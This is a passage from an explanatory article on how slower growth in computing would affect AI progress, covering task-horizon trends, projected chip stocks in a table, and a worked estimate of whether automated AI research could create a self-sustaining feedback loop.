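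Including human researchers in the model as well as computing makes little difference, since halving the growth of computing then slows the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. Allowing for diminishing returns to larger models, which the data weakly suggest, makes the delays much longer. The ability to do week-long tasks then arrives seven years late instead of two.

The weakest point is the claim that the horizon and computing grow in step. Task lengths have since grown much faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put it at roughly four months. Even at four months, with training compute growing 4x a year, the formula would require algorithms to improve about 24x a year. Either algorithmic progress sped up without a matching rise in computing, or new methods such as reinforcement learning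 changed the task length that a given amount of computing can achieve. Both possibilities make the predicted delays less certain, but neither shows that the new pace would continue if growth in computing slowed.

### Slower growth is not a wall

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread on his series about AI and computing. Epoch AI also expects the leading developers' growth in computing to slow within a few years, once they can no longer take chips from the rest of the market, but it sees no reason for progress to stop then. Even if spending on chips stayed level, companies would keep adding to their stock, each year's chips would be better than the last, and researchers could train new models on existing chips.

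The arithmetic supports this. Suppose manufacturers sell 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, bringing the total to 53 million. Suppose also that spending then stays flat while chips become 30% more cost-effective each year.

| End of year | Added during the year | Total sold | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 million | 53 million | – |
| 2027 | 43 million | 96 million | 1.8x |
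| 2028 | 56 million | 152 million | 1.6x |
| 2029 | 73 million | 224 million | 1.5x |

After three years, the world would have about four times as much computing, compared with 64 times as much if growth had continued at 4x a year. Developers used to the faster rate would notice the slowdown immediately, but the amount of computing would still be growing.

Most users might notice a shortage less. Epoch AI expects it to raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones, but it also expects those smaller models to catch up quickly with today's best because efficiency is improving.

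### Could automated research replace missing chips?

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast assumes that AI systems won't become good enough at research to start a feedback loop, in which they improve their own algorithms and the better algorithms produce better AI researchers, all on the same chips. Economists and AI forecasters call the extreme case a software-only singularity. If it happened, slow growth in computing would matter much less.

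Epoch AI's *The case for multi decade AI timelines* rejects this as a plausible way for AI's effect on the world to speed up tenfold, mostly because research also needs real-world data and computing power for experiments. An AI with a thousand ideas for a better training method would still need computing power to test them.

The equation in Whitfill and colleagues' appendix allows a rough test. They cite an estimate for OpenAI that gives research labour a weight of 0.67 and computing a weight of 0.33 in producing better algorithms. They also cite a figure suggesting that 1% more of both raises efficiency by 0.95% in the long run. With computing fixed, 1% more labour would then raise efficiency by 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.64%.

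Suppose AI does all the research, and that algorithms 1% more efficient let the same chips run 1% more AI researchers. Those researchers improve efficiency by a further 0.64%, which lets the chips run still more researchers, who add 0.41%, and so on. Including the original 1%, the gains add up to about 2.8%, so the feedback nearly triples the original improvement before dying away. The feedback would sustain itself only if each round were at least as large as the last, which means the 0.64 would have to reach 1.

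The figure could be higher than these estimates suggest. If research needed no experiments at all, it would be 0.95, close enough to 1 that a small error could change the result. The calculation also counts only the number of AI researchers. If they also became better at choosing experiments, they would learn more from each chip-hour of testing. Epoch AI based its forecasts in *AI in 2030* on algorithms and computing advancing together, but found rapid automation of AI research hard to rule out.

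Automated researchers would also need chips. A developer short of computing power would have to run them on the chips it uses for experiments, so each automated researcher it added would leave less computing power for testing ideas.
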